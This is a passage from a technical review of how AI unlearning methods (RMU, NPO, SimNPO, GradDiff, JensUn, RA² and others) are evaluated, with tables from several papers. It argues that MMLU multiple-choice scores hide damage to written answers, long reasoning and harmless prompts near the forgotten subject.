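SimNPO's accuracy on the retain questions was also misleadingly high. It rose from 52.6% to 84.2%, well above the original model's, but SimNPO had trained on those questions. On 100 new questions about neighbouring events, its accuracy fell from 60.1% to 50.4%.

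### The same methods on a different forget set

The size of the gap depends heavily on the data. Singh and colleagues also used RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting famous people, and had the model forget ten of them at once. The training text here is paragraphs instead of short questions and answers. They ran several methods on both forget sets with the same model, Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters).

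| Phi-3 Mini | Historical facts: forget-set accuracy | MMLU | Win rate | Famous people: forget-set accuracy | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 63.4% | 0.50 | 78.6% | 63.4% | 0.50 |
| JensUn | 3.0% | 59.9% | 0.51 | 6.1% | 63.2% | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 2.0% | 60.7% | 0.33 | 22.1% | 61.6% | 0.42 |
| NPO | 1.0% | 62.7% | 0.31 | 50.4% | 62.8% | 0.48 |
| SimNPO | 45.0% | 58.2% | 0.06 | 42.7% | 62.6% | 0.47 |

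(The MMLU column for famous people carries the label "Gen" in the paper. It stands for general ability, not for generated text.)

NPO had a win rate of 0.31 on one forget set and 0.48 on the other, possibly because it forgot far less in the second case. SimNPO removed a little under half of the targeted knowledge both times, so the amount forgotten doesn't explain why its win rate was 0.06 after unlearning the historical facts and 0.47 after unlearning the famous people.

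The retain loss may be responsible. SimNPO, NPO and GradDiff all train the model in the ordinary way to reproduce the retain text. In the history experiment, that text was answers a few words long, and SimNPO's retain loss had eight times the weight of its forget loss. In the famous people experiment, the retain text was paragraphs and the weights were reversed. The model trained with SimNPO may have learned from the history questions to answer everything in a few words. The learning rate and the number of epochs also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

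A separate experiment with GradDiff on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also suggests that some of the damage comes from the retain training, which was supposed to prevent it. With the retain weight raised from 0.5 to 0.98, the model forgot little: it still answered 67% of the forget questions, against 76% before unlearning. Its win rate was still only 0.18, damage that MMLU missed, since its score of 60.1% was slightly above the original's. JensUn also trains on the short retain answers, but its loss rewards the model for predicting what the original would have predicted, and its win rate stayed near 0.5.

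On Phi-3 Mini, a developer choosing by MMLU would also pick the wrong model. Unlearning the history questions lowered the MMLU score by 0.7 points with NPO and 3.5 with JensUn. But the judge rated the NPO model's answers clearly below the original model's, and the JensUn model's answers about equal to the original's.

Text can be varied and still poor, as it was with DPO, which trains the model to prefer refusals. After forgetting the famous people, Phi-3 Mini scored 61.9% on MMLU and 722 on repetitiveness (higher is less repetitive), slightly better than the original's 708. But its win rate was 0.20, and its accuracy on questions about people it should still have known fell from 60.8% to 24.4%. One likely explanation is that the model had begun to refuse ordinary questions, since refusals don't have to contain repetitive text.

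Reasoning can also suffer without much change in MMLU scores. In the same unlearning job, GradDiff lowered the model's score on Big-Bench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 37.6% to 7.3%, while its MMLU score fell by 1.8 points.

### Twelve methods in three families

Fan and colleagues compared the three families of methods. They removed WMDP's biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with twelve methods, running each for 125 training steps. They then measured retained ability with three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, MathQA (mathematical word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They also used two tests that require written answers: IFEval (instruction following) and GSM8K (school-level maths problems).

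The divergence-driven methods were GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and two variants of NPO designed to make forgotten knowledge harder to recover. They did about as well as the representation-misalignment methods on multiple choice but much worse on written answers. RMU had the best overall balance between forgetting and retained ability.

However, methods in the same family can differ in how much they damage written answers. TAR belongs to the same family as RMU and adds training against later tampering. It lost much more on written answers than RMU did.

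The methods that teach refusals also varied in how much ability they preserved. DPO had no clear advantage over the divergence-driven methods on MMLU, which may be why researchers have seen little benefit in it. But on IFEval and GSM8K it stayed close to the original model, a strength that the MMLU scores did not show. IDK+AP, another refusal method, retained much less ability. Fan and colleagues suspected that its loss forces the refusals too abruptly. When they trained with DPO for a few epochs before switching to IDK+AP, the model kept more of its abilities and still forgot the targeted material, which fits their explanation.

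DPO did better here than after forgetting the famous people, when its win rate was 0.20. The two experiments used different models, forget sets and tests, and neither shows how well DPO works in general.

Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B to test whether the contrast between them was specific to Llama. The two methods caused similar amounts of forgetting, with accuracy on the WMDP questions at 36% for NPO and 32% for RMU.

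| Qwen2.5-14B after unlearning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 72% | 76% |
| MathQA (multiple choice) | 51% | 53% |
| GSM8K (written) | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval (written) | 14% | 45% |

The multiple-choice scores differ by at most 4 points, while the GSM8K scores differ by 90. RMU scored 90% on GSM8K, so it can't have lost more than 10 points there. The paper gives no scores for the original Qwen model, so RMU's 45% on IFEval could be close to the original score or far below it.

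For the overall ranking, Fan and colleagues combined the tests of each kind with a harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i}$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the scores on $n$ tests. This average is always pulled towards the lowest score, and it is zero if any one score is zero. Applied to the table, it gives 0.60 for NPO and 0.62 for RMU on multiple choice, but 0 and 0.60 on written answers. An ordinary average would give NPO 0.07 on written answers, so the choice matters little here. It would matter more for a model that failed at maths and followed instructions well. One of the NPO variants also used GSM8K during unlearning, so its score on that test says less about what other training would have preserved.

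MMLU scores did reflect some of NPO's damage to the Llama model. In an experiment on quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, the NPO model scored 46% before quantisation and the RMU model scored 60%. Batorski and Swoboda measured 65% for the original model, so NPO had lost nearly half of its margin above the 25% expected from guessing. These figures fit poorly with the finding that the two families do about equally well on multiple choice, although that comparison also includes MathQA and TruthfulQA. Most evaluators would notice a drop to 46%, so the Qwen experiment is the clearer case of hidden damage.

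The methods that wrote worst also appeared to forget best. Fan and colleagues measured how often a written answer to a WMDP question implied the correct one:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Answers that imply the correct one |
|---|---|
| Original | 70% |
| ELM (refusal-based) | 38% |
| DPO (refusal-based) | 24% |
| RMU (representation misalignment) | 16% |
| GradDiff (divergence-driven) | 3% |
| NPO (divergence-driven) | 2% |
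| SimNPO (divergence-driven) | 0% |

Fan and colleagues link NPO's low figure to its broken writing. Evaluators who test forgetting with written answers and utility with multiple-choice questions could therefore reward a method twice for the same damage, because broken text lowers the forgetting score, as intended, but barely changes the utility score.

### How much depends on tuning

Every method has settings that control how aggressively it forgets, and changing them can open or close the gap. Singh and colleagues report results at several learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. The table shows results for gradient ascent on the famous people and RMU on the historical facts. RMU's win rates here come from 100 prompts, so their standard error can be as large as 0.05.

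| | Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy | MMLU | Repetitiveness score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phi-3 Mini, original** | | 78.6% | 63.4% | 708 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 3×10⁻⁸ | 68.7% | 63.2% | 708 | 0.45 |
| | 7×10⁻⁸ | 2.3% | 57.2% | 69 | not reported |
| | 1×10⁻⁷ | 0.0% | 38.9% | 43 | not reported |
| **Llama-3.2-3B, original** | | 76% | 59.6% | 637 | 0.50 |
| RMU | 1×10⁻⁵ | 35% | 58.6% | 630 | 0.39 |
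| | 2×10⁻⁵ | 19% | 56.6% | 626 | 0.38 |
| | 5×10⁻⁵ | 16% | 52.4% | 624 | 0.36 |
| | 7×10⁻⁵ | 12% | 49.6% | 618 | 0.38 |
| | 1×10⁻⁴ | 14% | 44.8% | 607 | 0.20 |

With gradient ascent, text generation failed at a lower learning rate than MMLU performance did. At the lowest rate, the model was almost unharmed but had forgotten little. At slightly more than twice that rate, the repetitiveness score fell by 90%, while the model kept 84% of its MMLU margin above chance. MMLU also fell steeply only at the highest rate. In a run of ten epochs instead of five, gradient ascent again scored 57.2% on MMLU, with a win rate of 0.01. Researchers could therefore report gradient ascent as harmless, as damaging in a way that MMLU doesn't detect, or as damaging on every measure, depending on which learning rate they chose within a roughly threefold range.

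RMU shows the opposite order. Between the lowest learning rate and 7×10⁻⁵, its MMLU score fell by 9 points, to 10 below the original model's, while its text stayed varied and its win rate barely changed. The revised version of the paper uses 7×10⁻⁵ for RMU. An evaluator who looked only at win rate would miss this loss, perhaps because everyday instructions don't require much of the specialised knowledge that MMLU tests.

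The other methods' win rates on the historical facts stayed low even with gentler settings. At half its usual learning rate, GradDiff still answered 42% of the forget questions and scored 59.9% on MMLU, but its win rate was only 0.26. Across three learning rates, NPO's MMLU score stayed between 57.2% and 57.8%, and its win rate between 0.11 and 0.15. SimNPO's win rate stayed between 0.06 and 0.12 at all six retain weights in the paper. Overly aggressive settings therefore don't fully explain the low win rates on this forget set, although a different retain set might have raised them.

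Longer training widened some gaps. GradDiff's win rate fell from 0.18 after 200 steps to 0.03 after 1,000. JensUn's win rate was still 0.46 after 1,000 steps and fell to 0.39 after 2,000.

Fan and colleagues also varied the settings of RMU, SimNPO and DPO. SimNPO's forgetting improved more than RMU's, but its retained ability fell more. This again suggests that the difference between these methods is not just due to one unlucky setting.

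### Who ran the comparisons

JensUn's lead deserves some scepticism because its inventors ran the comparison. They did tune the other methods, keeping a default weight on the forget loss for each and searching over the learning rate and the retain weight. But they chose the settings by their own view of the best trade-off, and they report that they could not make another competitor, NPO+SAM, work on their data. Win rate also suits JensUn, because both the measure and JensUn's retain loss use the original model as their standard.

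This problem has less effect on the gap between MMLU scores and writing quality. A poorly tuned competitor would make JensUn look better than it is, but if MMLU were an adequate test, the competitor's MMLU score should have fallen along with its writing quality. The MMLU scores of SimNPO and GradDiff hardly fell.

In the twelve-method comparison, by contrast, the results went against the authors' interests. Members of their research group invented SimNPO and both NPO variants, three of the five divergence-driven methods that did badly on written answers. Others invented RMU, which did best. Li and colleagues, who invented RMU, had an interest in its good MT-Bench scores, but these two later papers by other researchers also found that it preserved writing better than the divergence-driven methods did.

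## On which tasks and prompts does the hidden damage appear?

How much damage MMLU misses depends on the unlearning method, the forget set, the settings and what the evaluator asks the model to do. Problems that need long written reasoning and harmless questions close to the forgotten subject both reveal damage that is hard to detect from a steady MMLU score.

### Long reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace can run to thousands of tokens, so errors have far more room to build up than in a one-letter answer. The trace also complicates unlearning, because it can contain a dangerous answer that the final response leaves out.

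Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, tried to remove WMDP's hazardous knowledge from both the answers and the traces. They used two open models, of 8 and 14 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They compared RMU with four extensions of it:

- ZeroThink starts every response with an empty trace, to make the model skip its reasoning.
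- The reflection penalty makes words such as "wait" and "but" less likely, since they often begin a new step of reasoning.
- R²MU-v0 has the model write traces about the forget text, then pushes the activations on those traces in a random direction, as RMU does with the text itself.
- R²MU does the same and adds a retain loss, which keeps the activations on worked maths solutions close to the original model's.

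Besides MMLU, the evaluation included three reasoning tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, MATH-500 has 500 competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in graduate-level science.

| | MMLU | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8B, original** | 53.0% | 33.3% | 86.0% | 38.9% |
| RMU | 46.0% | 26.0% | 86.4% | 36.0% |
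| RMU + ZeroThink | 46.8% | 23.3% | 86.0% | 35.4% |
| RMU + reflection penalty | 47.2% | 26.7% | 80.0% | 32.8% |
| R²MU-v0 | 45.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| R²MU | 46.4% | 33.3% | 84.2% | 40.4% |
| **14B, original** | 73.4% | 53.3% | 93.8% | 50.0% |
| RMU | 68.2% | 33.3% | 72.9% | 40.5% |
| RMU + ZeroThink | 69.3% | 30.0% | 72.2% | 39.9% |
| RMU + reflection penalty | 68.6% | 30.0% | 66.6% | 35.4% |
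| R²MU-v0 | 68.2% | 6.7% | 26.2% | 17.7% |
| R²MU | 68.4% | 50.0% | 91.0% | 48.0% |

On the 8B model, R²MU-v0 scored zero on all three reasoning tests, while its MMLU score was within half a point of plain RMU's. All five methods lowered MMLU by 6 to 7 points, so an evaluator would know that unlearning had done some damage. But the evaluator couldn't tell from MMLU that one of the five models had failed every problem on the reasoning tests and that another had lost nothing on MATH-500.

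R²MU-v0 scored zero on GPQA Diamond, probably because it never produced an answer that the evaluators could read. GPQA Diamond is a four-option test like MMLU, so random guessing would score about 25%. A model that guessed on all 198 questions would have less than one chance in a trillion trillion of getting every one wrong. The paper describes the model's 45.6% on MMLU only as zero-shot accuracy, but that score is hard to explain if the model had to write out its reasoning there too.

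Wang and colleagues write that R²MU-v0 scored zero on all tasks, but their figures show this only for the smaller model. With R²MU-v0, the 14B model still solved 26.2% of MATH-500, though its GPQA score of 17.7% was below chance. Its MMLU scores with R²MU-v0 and RMU differed by 0.01 points.

R²MU-v0 exists mainly to show what happens without the extra retain loss, and nobody recommends using it, so the results for plain RMU matter more in practice. On the 14B model, RMU lost 5 points on MMLU and 21 on MATH-500. R²MU scored almost the same as RMU on MMLU but lost only 3 points on MATH-500. The result was similar in a second experiment that used unsafe requests as the forget set instead. RMU scored 72.2% on MATH-500 and R²MU scored 93.0%, while their MMLU scores were 0.1 points apart. RMU's 20-point loss on AIME is weaker evidence because it amounts to six problems.

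NPO did worse than RMU. The 14B model scored zero on all three reasoning tests after unlearning with NPO, though the paper gives no MMLU score for NPO. Fan and colleagues reported the same kind of collapse on GSM8K in a model that doesn't reason at length.

Part of the cause is the retain set. RMU's retain text was Wikitext, which contains no reasoning traces, so the retain loss did not directly preserve the model's ability to write them. When Wang and colleagues raised the weight on the maths solutions from 0.25 to 1.0, the 8B model's MATH-500 score rose from 40.0% to 84.2%. Its GPQA score also recovered, although the added solutions were all mathematical. The length of the traces may also contribute, but the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of R²MU-v0's loss, which directly targets reasoning traces.

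Two later papers are less favourable to R²MU. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models that also take images, found that every method that changes the weights lowered its measure of general reasoning. R²MU often got stuck repeating "wait" or "thinking". Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, had models forget fictional authors and found that R²MU's reasoning collapsed on 95% to 100% of the forget-set prompts. In one example, the model looped without closing its reasoning trace, so it never reached an answer. That result concerns only questions the model was supposed to fail, and each paper promotes a competing method. Still, the high maths scores that R²MU's inventors report may not carry over to other models and forget sets.

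### Thirteen scores with no clear difference

Some unlearned models do well on written tests. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, added a term to SimNPO that pushes the model's internal representations of forget examples away from those of retain examples. They then ran eight standard tests on Llama-3.2-3B after it had unlearned a set of invented authors. The table shows five of the thirteen resulting scores.

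| Llama-3.2-3B | SimNPO | SimNPO with the added term | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0% | 59.3% | 0.59 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 64.4% | 65.4% | 0.53 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 45.1% | 41.5% | 0.67 |
| MBPP (programming) | 44.8% | 44.2% | 0.19 |
| IFEval (instructions, strict) | 48.2% | 48.6% | 0.12 |

Eight scores rose and five fell. Two IFEval scores, which have no standard error, fell by about one point or less. None of the other differences was larger than 1.2 standard errors. Tang and Khanna conclude that the model's abilities were preserved.

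However, both columns describe unlearned models, with no results for the original model. The comparison shows that the added term did no detectable further harm, but not how much harm SimNPO had already done. The smaller tests could also miss a sizeable loss. HumanEval has 164 problems, and the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so a real drop of 10 points might go undetected.

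The scores rule out a general collapse, since a model that wrote garbled text could not solve 64% of GSM8K. The same base model had a win rate of only 0.10 after unlearning historical facts with SimNPO, so the method doesn't ruin a model's writing in every setting.

The added term did damage answers to questions about the forgotten authors. A gibberish classifier gave SimNPO's answers an average probability of 0.87 of being clean text, which fell to 0.59 with the term at full strength. Neither model ever refused. At 0.3 of full strength, the answers were slightly cleaner than plain SimNPO's. Tang and Khanna say that the damage is confined to forget-set questions, but their evidence comes from those questions and from unrelated general tests, so it doesn't show what happens to harmless questions on related topics.

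### Harmless questions near the forgotten subject

Real requests don't divide neatly into dangerous and unrelated ones. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, give the example of someone asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. Botox is a medicine made from botulinum toxin, which is also a potential weapon. A forget-adjacent prompt is a harmless request that mentions, or follows, material from the forgotten subject. *RA²* calls a model's performance on such prompts its forget-adjacent utility, and defines the gap as

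$$\Delta_{\text{adj}} = U_{\text{ret}} - U_{\text{adj}}$$

where $U_{\text{ret}}$ is the score on ordinary questions and $U_{\text{adj}}$ the score on the same kind of question after the change to the prompt. The correct answer has to stay the same and has to be harmless.

Two of the paper's tests are modified versions of MMLU. In one of them, perturbed MMLU, a term from the forgotten subject replaces one of the wrong options. For example, in a question that asks what a keloid is, the correct option is a firm mass of scar tissue, and "SARS-CoV-2" replaces a wrong option. This design comes from *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), which also found that phrases from hazardous documents do more harm the more closely they resemble those documents.

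The other test puts a complete WMDP question, with its answer, before an MMLU question and scores only the MMLU question. In one example, a question about telling natural epidemics from deliberate attacks precedes a problem in abstract algebra. The design follows *SEPS* (2025), which found that a forget question lowers performance on a harmless one whether the forget question comes first or second.

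The table shows Zephyr-7B after unlearning WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material. RMU-LAT is RMU with adversarial training on the model's internal activations, meant to make the forgetting harder to undo. KUDA also displaces activations. RA², the paper's own method, moves activations towards those of ordinary text.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP average (lower is better) | MMLU | Perturbed MMLU | WMDP question, then MMLU |
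|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.9% | 58.1% | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| RMU | 27.0% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 29.4% |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6% | 57.5% | 46.5% | 24.6% |
| KUDA | 28.2% | 55.3% | 22.9% | 22.7% |
| GradDiff | 28.5% | 51.2% | 47.4% | 27.6% |
| SimNPO | 31.4% | 52.5% | 50.1% | 33.6% |
| NPO | 29.9% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 45.3% |
| RA² | 29.4% | 56.6% | 56.7% | 41.8% |

RMU scored 56.4% on ordinary MMLU, 51.5% when one wrong option was changed, and 29.4%, not far above guessing, after a WMDP question. Its averages over ten runs with different random seeds were similar, at 56.5%, 52.6% and 29.5%.

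RMU's drop from 56.4% to 51.5% also understates the damage. Replacing a plausible wrong answer with an absurd one should make a question easier, and the original model's score did rise, from 58.1% to 61.1%. Compared with the original model on the same test, RMU scored less than 2 points lower on ordinary MMLU, nearly 10 points lower on perturbed MMLU, and more than 26 points lower after a WMDP question.

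MMLU scores would again be a misleading way to choose a method. RMU-LAT has the highest MMLU score of the unlearned models but the second-lowest score on both modified tests. KUDA scores within 3 points of the original model on MMLU, but below chance when a single irrelevant option names something from the forgotten subject.

On Qwen3-8B, more of the damage was visible in the ordinary MMLU score, which RMU lowered from 72.9% to 57.3%. After a WMDP question, the RMU model scored 44.5% on MMLU, against 73.0% for the original model. RA² lowered the ordinary score less, to 66.6%, but the score still fell to 50.6% after a WMDP question.

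A third test changes only a short label in front of the question. An accounting problem, for example, comes with either "general biology" or "biosecurity risk" as its context. With the "biosecurity risk" label, RMU scored 50.0%, RMU-LAT 42.2% and the original model 53.1%. Nearly all the scores are close to multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test has only 64 questions. The standard error would then be about 6 points, so the 3.1-point gap between RMU and the original model could be due to chance.

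The damage is easier to see in written answers. When asked what pigment gives plants their green color, the RMU model correctly replied, "Chlorophyll, gives plants their green color". When the same question came with a note saying that the prompt appeared in a biosecurity risk review and requested no operational instructions, the model answered "This is a saaaa". The RMU-LAT model also answered the plain question correctly, but with the note it produced a string of single letters and short words separated by slashes. RA² answered correctly both times. The model unlearned with gradient ascent produced junk both times, so the plain question was enough to expose its damage.

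The researchers picked this example to illustrate their point, along with a similar one about red blood cells, in which RMU began to describe people involved in accidents in 2019. But other groups have found the same weakness in RMU. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) took models that had unlearned historical facts and tested them on ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", which has many uses besides naming the lost space shuttle. RMU answered all ten with gibberish when the word was capitalized, which suggests that the model had learned to react to that particular token. Everyday instructions are unlikely to mention a space shuttle often, and RMU had tied for the best win rate on them in Singh and colleagues' experiments on historical facts.

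Other methods behaved differently on the ten questions. GradDiff's answers were badly degraded with or without the capital letter. JensUn, which trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions from the forget set, inserted "No" into six answers with the capital and two without. A revised version of JensUn and a method called PDU stayed fluent throughout, although PDU had left much of the targeted knowledge in place. Hu and colleagues put forget-set keywords into the wrong options of MMLU questions and likewise report that some methods overreact to such words, without claiming that all do.

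### The direction in which unlearning pushes

RMU may be weak near the forgotten subject because it pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a random point. When a harmless question contains a hazardous term, the activations for that term probably move there too, so the later layers must compute the answer partly from a state that ordinary text never produces.

*RA²* describes this geometrically. Suppose that the activations of ordinary text lie, near a given point, on a roughly flat patch with mean $\mu_z$. The distance of an activation $u$ from the patch is then

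$$D_z(u) = \lVert N_z(u-\mu_z)\rVert_2^2$$

where $N_z$ keeps only the part of a vector that points off the patch. A random target almost always lies off it. RA² instead stores 5,000 activations from ordinary text, finds the three nearest to each forget-set activation and trains the model to move towards a weighted average of them. The forget text loses its original representation, but the new one should still be something that later layers can use.

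The most useful test of this idea changes the direction of the push and leaves the rest of the method alone.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP average | MMLU | Perturbed MMLU | WMDP question, then MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 53.9% | 58.9% | 61.1% | 55.8% |
| Towards ordinary text | 30.6% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 44.6% |
| At a right angle | 28.5% | 57.3% | 46.7% | 24.0% |
| Away from ordinary text | 29.3% | 57.2% | 24.9% | 25.9% |

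Across twelve directions, the MMLU score stayed between 56.7% and 57.3%, while the perturbed MMLU score ranged from 23.9% to 57.2%. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between methods, because methods differ in many ways at once. The model pushed away from ordinary text scored slightly higher on MMLU than the one pushed towards it, but its accuracy fell to chance when the questions included a single irrelevant option.

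RA² still scores 14 points lower than the original model after a WMDP question, so it doesn't solve the problem. Its developers also ran the comparison, and some competing methods did surprisingly badly. For example, JensUn's MMLU score fell to 24%, although JensUn's developers had kept that score close to the original model's on other forget sets. Poorly chosen settings could explain this.

NPO's results don't fit the geometric account well. By the paper's analysis, NPO pushes activations in the same direction as gradient ascent and has no target in ordinary text, yet it scored 45.3% after a WMDP question, higher than RA². Its written answers look much worse. One test measures ROUGE-L recall, the share of words in the original model's answer that reappear in the same order in the unlearned model's answer. On ordinary questions with no hazardous content, NPO scored 0.19, gradient ascent 0.23,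 RMU 0.56 and RA² 0.57. The NPO model in that test may come from a different training run. If the results carry over, NPO's good score near the forgotten subject would also come from ranking the options.

### The ranking of an answer and its likelihood

For six of the models, *RA²* goes beyond ranking and reports the log-likelihood of the complete correct answer, both letter and text, on 500 questions from each modified test. It also has the models write the option text, up to 32 tokens, and counts the degenerate outputs. In the table, "W→M" means a WMDP question followed by an MMLU question.

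| Zephyr-7B | Perturbed MMLU: accuracy | Log-likelihood | Degenerate | W→M: accuracy | Log-likelihood | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1% | −3.52 | 0% | 55.9% | −10.99 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 30.7% | −435.88 | 100% | 25.6% | −472.27 | 100% |
| GradDiff | 47.4% | −673.02 | 100% | 27.6% | −757.97 | 100% |
| RMU | 51.5% | −8.30 | 0% | 29.4% | −14.72 | 0% |
| RMU-LAT | 46.5% | −39.81 | 0.2% | 24.6% | −95.42 | 1.8% |
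| RA² | 56.7% | −8.17 | 0.2% | 41.8% | −11.00 | 0% |

The model unlearned with GradDiff still chose the right option for 47.4% of the perturbed questions and 51.2% of the ordinary ones, but every output it wrote was degenerate. The log-likelihood of the correct answer fell from −3.52 to −673, which corresponds to a drop in typical probability from about 3% to about $10^{-292}$. The answers average just under eight words, so the probability fell by a factor of about $5\times10^{37}$ per word.

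Multiple-choice accuracy can survive a drop in log-likelihood shared by all four options, because their order stays the same. The log-likelihood of the correct answer still falls by the full amount, so measuring it reveals the damage. This measurement uses given text and doesn't require the model to write anything, so GradDiff's damage was present even without the model's own errors to trigger it.

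The figures don't show how much of the drop is in the answer letter and how much is in the option text after it. The accuracy test uses only the letter. Most of the drop could be in the option text, in which case the letters might have kept a reasonable share of the probability.

The paper also doesn't state whether the accuracies and the likelihoods come from the same trained copy of each model. This matters for GradDiff, whose MMLU score had a standard deviation of 7 points across ten seeds. But a mismatch between copies is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. Over those ten seeds, GradDiff averaged 50.8% on MMLU and 47.3% on perturbed MMLU, close to the scores above. It also scored 0.0 on a version of TruthfulQA that grades written answers, where the original model scored 34.8.

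RMU-LAT shows damage that a count of degenerate outputs can miss, because wrong answers can be varied and of normal length. On perturbed MMLU, only 0.2% of its outputs were empty, very short or highly repetitive, but each word of the correct answer was about 110 times less likely than in the original model. After a WMDP question, each word was about 57,000 times less likely, and still only 1.8% of outputs counted as degenerate. The written answers also got worse, with their ROUGE-L overlap with the correct option text at 5.5%, compared with 27.9% for the original model.

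Measuring the likelihood of the correct answer can also miss damage. After a WMDP question, RA² gave the correct answer almost the same log-likelihood as the original model (−11.00 against −10.99), but chose the correct option 14 percentage points less often. Under RMU, the correct answer's log-likelihood fell by 3.73, which makes the whole answer about 40 times less likely but each word only about 1.6 times less likely, while accuracy dropped nearly to chance. You can't tell from either change in likelihood how often the correct answer stopped ranking above the wrong ones.

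## Can the multiple-choice test be repaired?

The multiple-choice test is worth keeping for several reasons. Ranking four letters takes one prediction per question, compared with 300 for a 300-token answer. The test needs no judge model and involves no random sampling, so the same model and prompt give practically the same score every time. Dropping it would make new results hard to compare with the WMDP papers that have reported MMLU since 2024. It also detects some damage that other tests miss. At higher RMU learning rates, for example, MMLU fell by 9 points while the win rate barely changed.

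Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, want to replace multiple choice with answer matching, but suggest reporting both scores for now because developers might train a model to write answers that fool the automatic grader. A model that did well on answer matching but not on multiple choice would then look suspicious.

### More from the same prediction

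The easiest repair is to report option mass, the total probability of the listed options, next to accuracy. The evaluator already has the probabilities needed to calculate it. If unlearning had made all four letters less likely than junk tokens, a low option mass would show it.

A healthy model can also have low option mass, because it may begin with "The" or "Because" and go on to answer well. The evaluator therefore has to compare the unlearned model with the original on the same prompt and check which tokens gained the probability. Option mass also covers only one token, so a model that prints the right letter and then produces damaged text would pass.

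A yes-or-no version of the same repair checks whether the right letter scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other three letters. In *Rethinking Generative Large Language Model Evaluation for Semantic Comprehension*, Wei, Chen and Luo (2024) scored 24 ordinary models both ways on eleven benchmarks, including MMLU. The two average accuracies differed by less than 1 point for 15 of the models and by at most 5.3 points. A much larger gap after unlearning would be a warning sign of damaged text generation.

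*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* used this version as one of three ways to pose WMDP questions:

- **CHOOSE:** the right letter has the highest probability of the four letters.
- **OPTION:** the right letter has the highest probability in the whole vocabulary.
- **GENERATE:** the model writes an answer by greedy decoding, and it matches the text of the right option.

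The researchers used the first 100 questions in each WMDP subject to test four versions of Zephyr-7B: the original, an RMU model that had unlearned biology and cybersecurity, and two NPO models that had each unlearned one of those subjects. For each question, they searched for the shortest string of extra tokens that would make the model give the right answer, and counted a success if the string was short enough.

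The three tasks gave different results on forgetting. RMU and NPO both lowered the success rate only slightly under CHOOSE but a lot under OPTION. Under GENERATE, RMU lowered it, but NPO raised it above the original model's.

For GENERATE, the researchers also report a compression ratio, which is the length of the answer divided by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. A higher ratio means that the answer is easier to extract. These are the medians:

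| WMDP subject | Original | RMU | NPO, biology | NPO, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.00 | 1.83 | 2.10 | 2.75 |
| Chemistry | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 1.63 |

By this measure, NPO did make the forgotten answers harder to extract, though less so than RMU. So even with a single task format, evaluators can reach different conclusions depending on how they summarise the results.

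None of the models had unlearned chemistry, so the chemistry questions can serve as a retain evaluation. Under CHOOSE and OPTION, RMU's success rate on them was close to the original model's, while the NPO models' rates were lower. The researchers conclude that RMU preserves harmless knowledge better than NPO. The GENERATE results add little support, because the medians differ by at most 0.10. At the 60th percentile, the NPO model that had unlearned cybersecurity matches the original at 2.00, and RMU is lower at 1.77.

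These results are also weak evidence about ordinary writing. A success means that some string of tokens can make the model produce the right answer, and a model that writes junk for normal users might still answer correctly when given such a string. Plain prompts for the three tasks would be more useful for testing retained abilities. A gap between CHOOSE and OPTION would then mean that other tokens outrank the letters, and a further drop under GENERATE would suggest trouble writing out the answer.

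### Scoring the option text

Ranking the full option texts can help when a model has become stuck on one letter. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) found such a case outside unlearning. They compressed the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B until each weight in its main layers had one of only three values. The compressed model scored 22.97% on MMLU, but it answered "A" to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions (98.6%), so its score reflected little more than how often A is the right answer. A low multiple-choice score like this could hide abilities that the model still has, which is the opposite of the usual error in unlearning.

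Malik and colleagues switched to the average log-probability of the option text. On ten other benchmarks, the compressed model then averaged 43.8%, compared with 56.3% for the original, so it could still tell many right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, however, the new rule created a new problem:

| MMLU accuracy | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own letter | 44.7% | 23.0% |
| Ranking the option texts | 27.0% | 27.3% |
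| Probe | 43.8% | 26.7% |

The probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from the model's internal activations. It found almost no trace of the right answers in the compressed model, which suggests that the knowledge was gone. The letter score had been about right, though for a bad reason. After further training, the compressed model used all four letters more freely but still scored only 24.3%.

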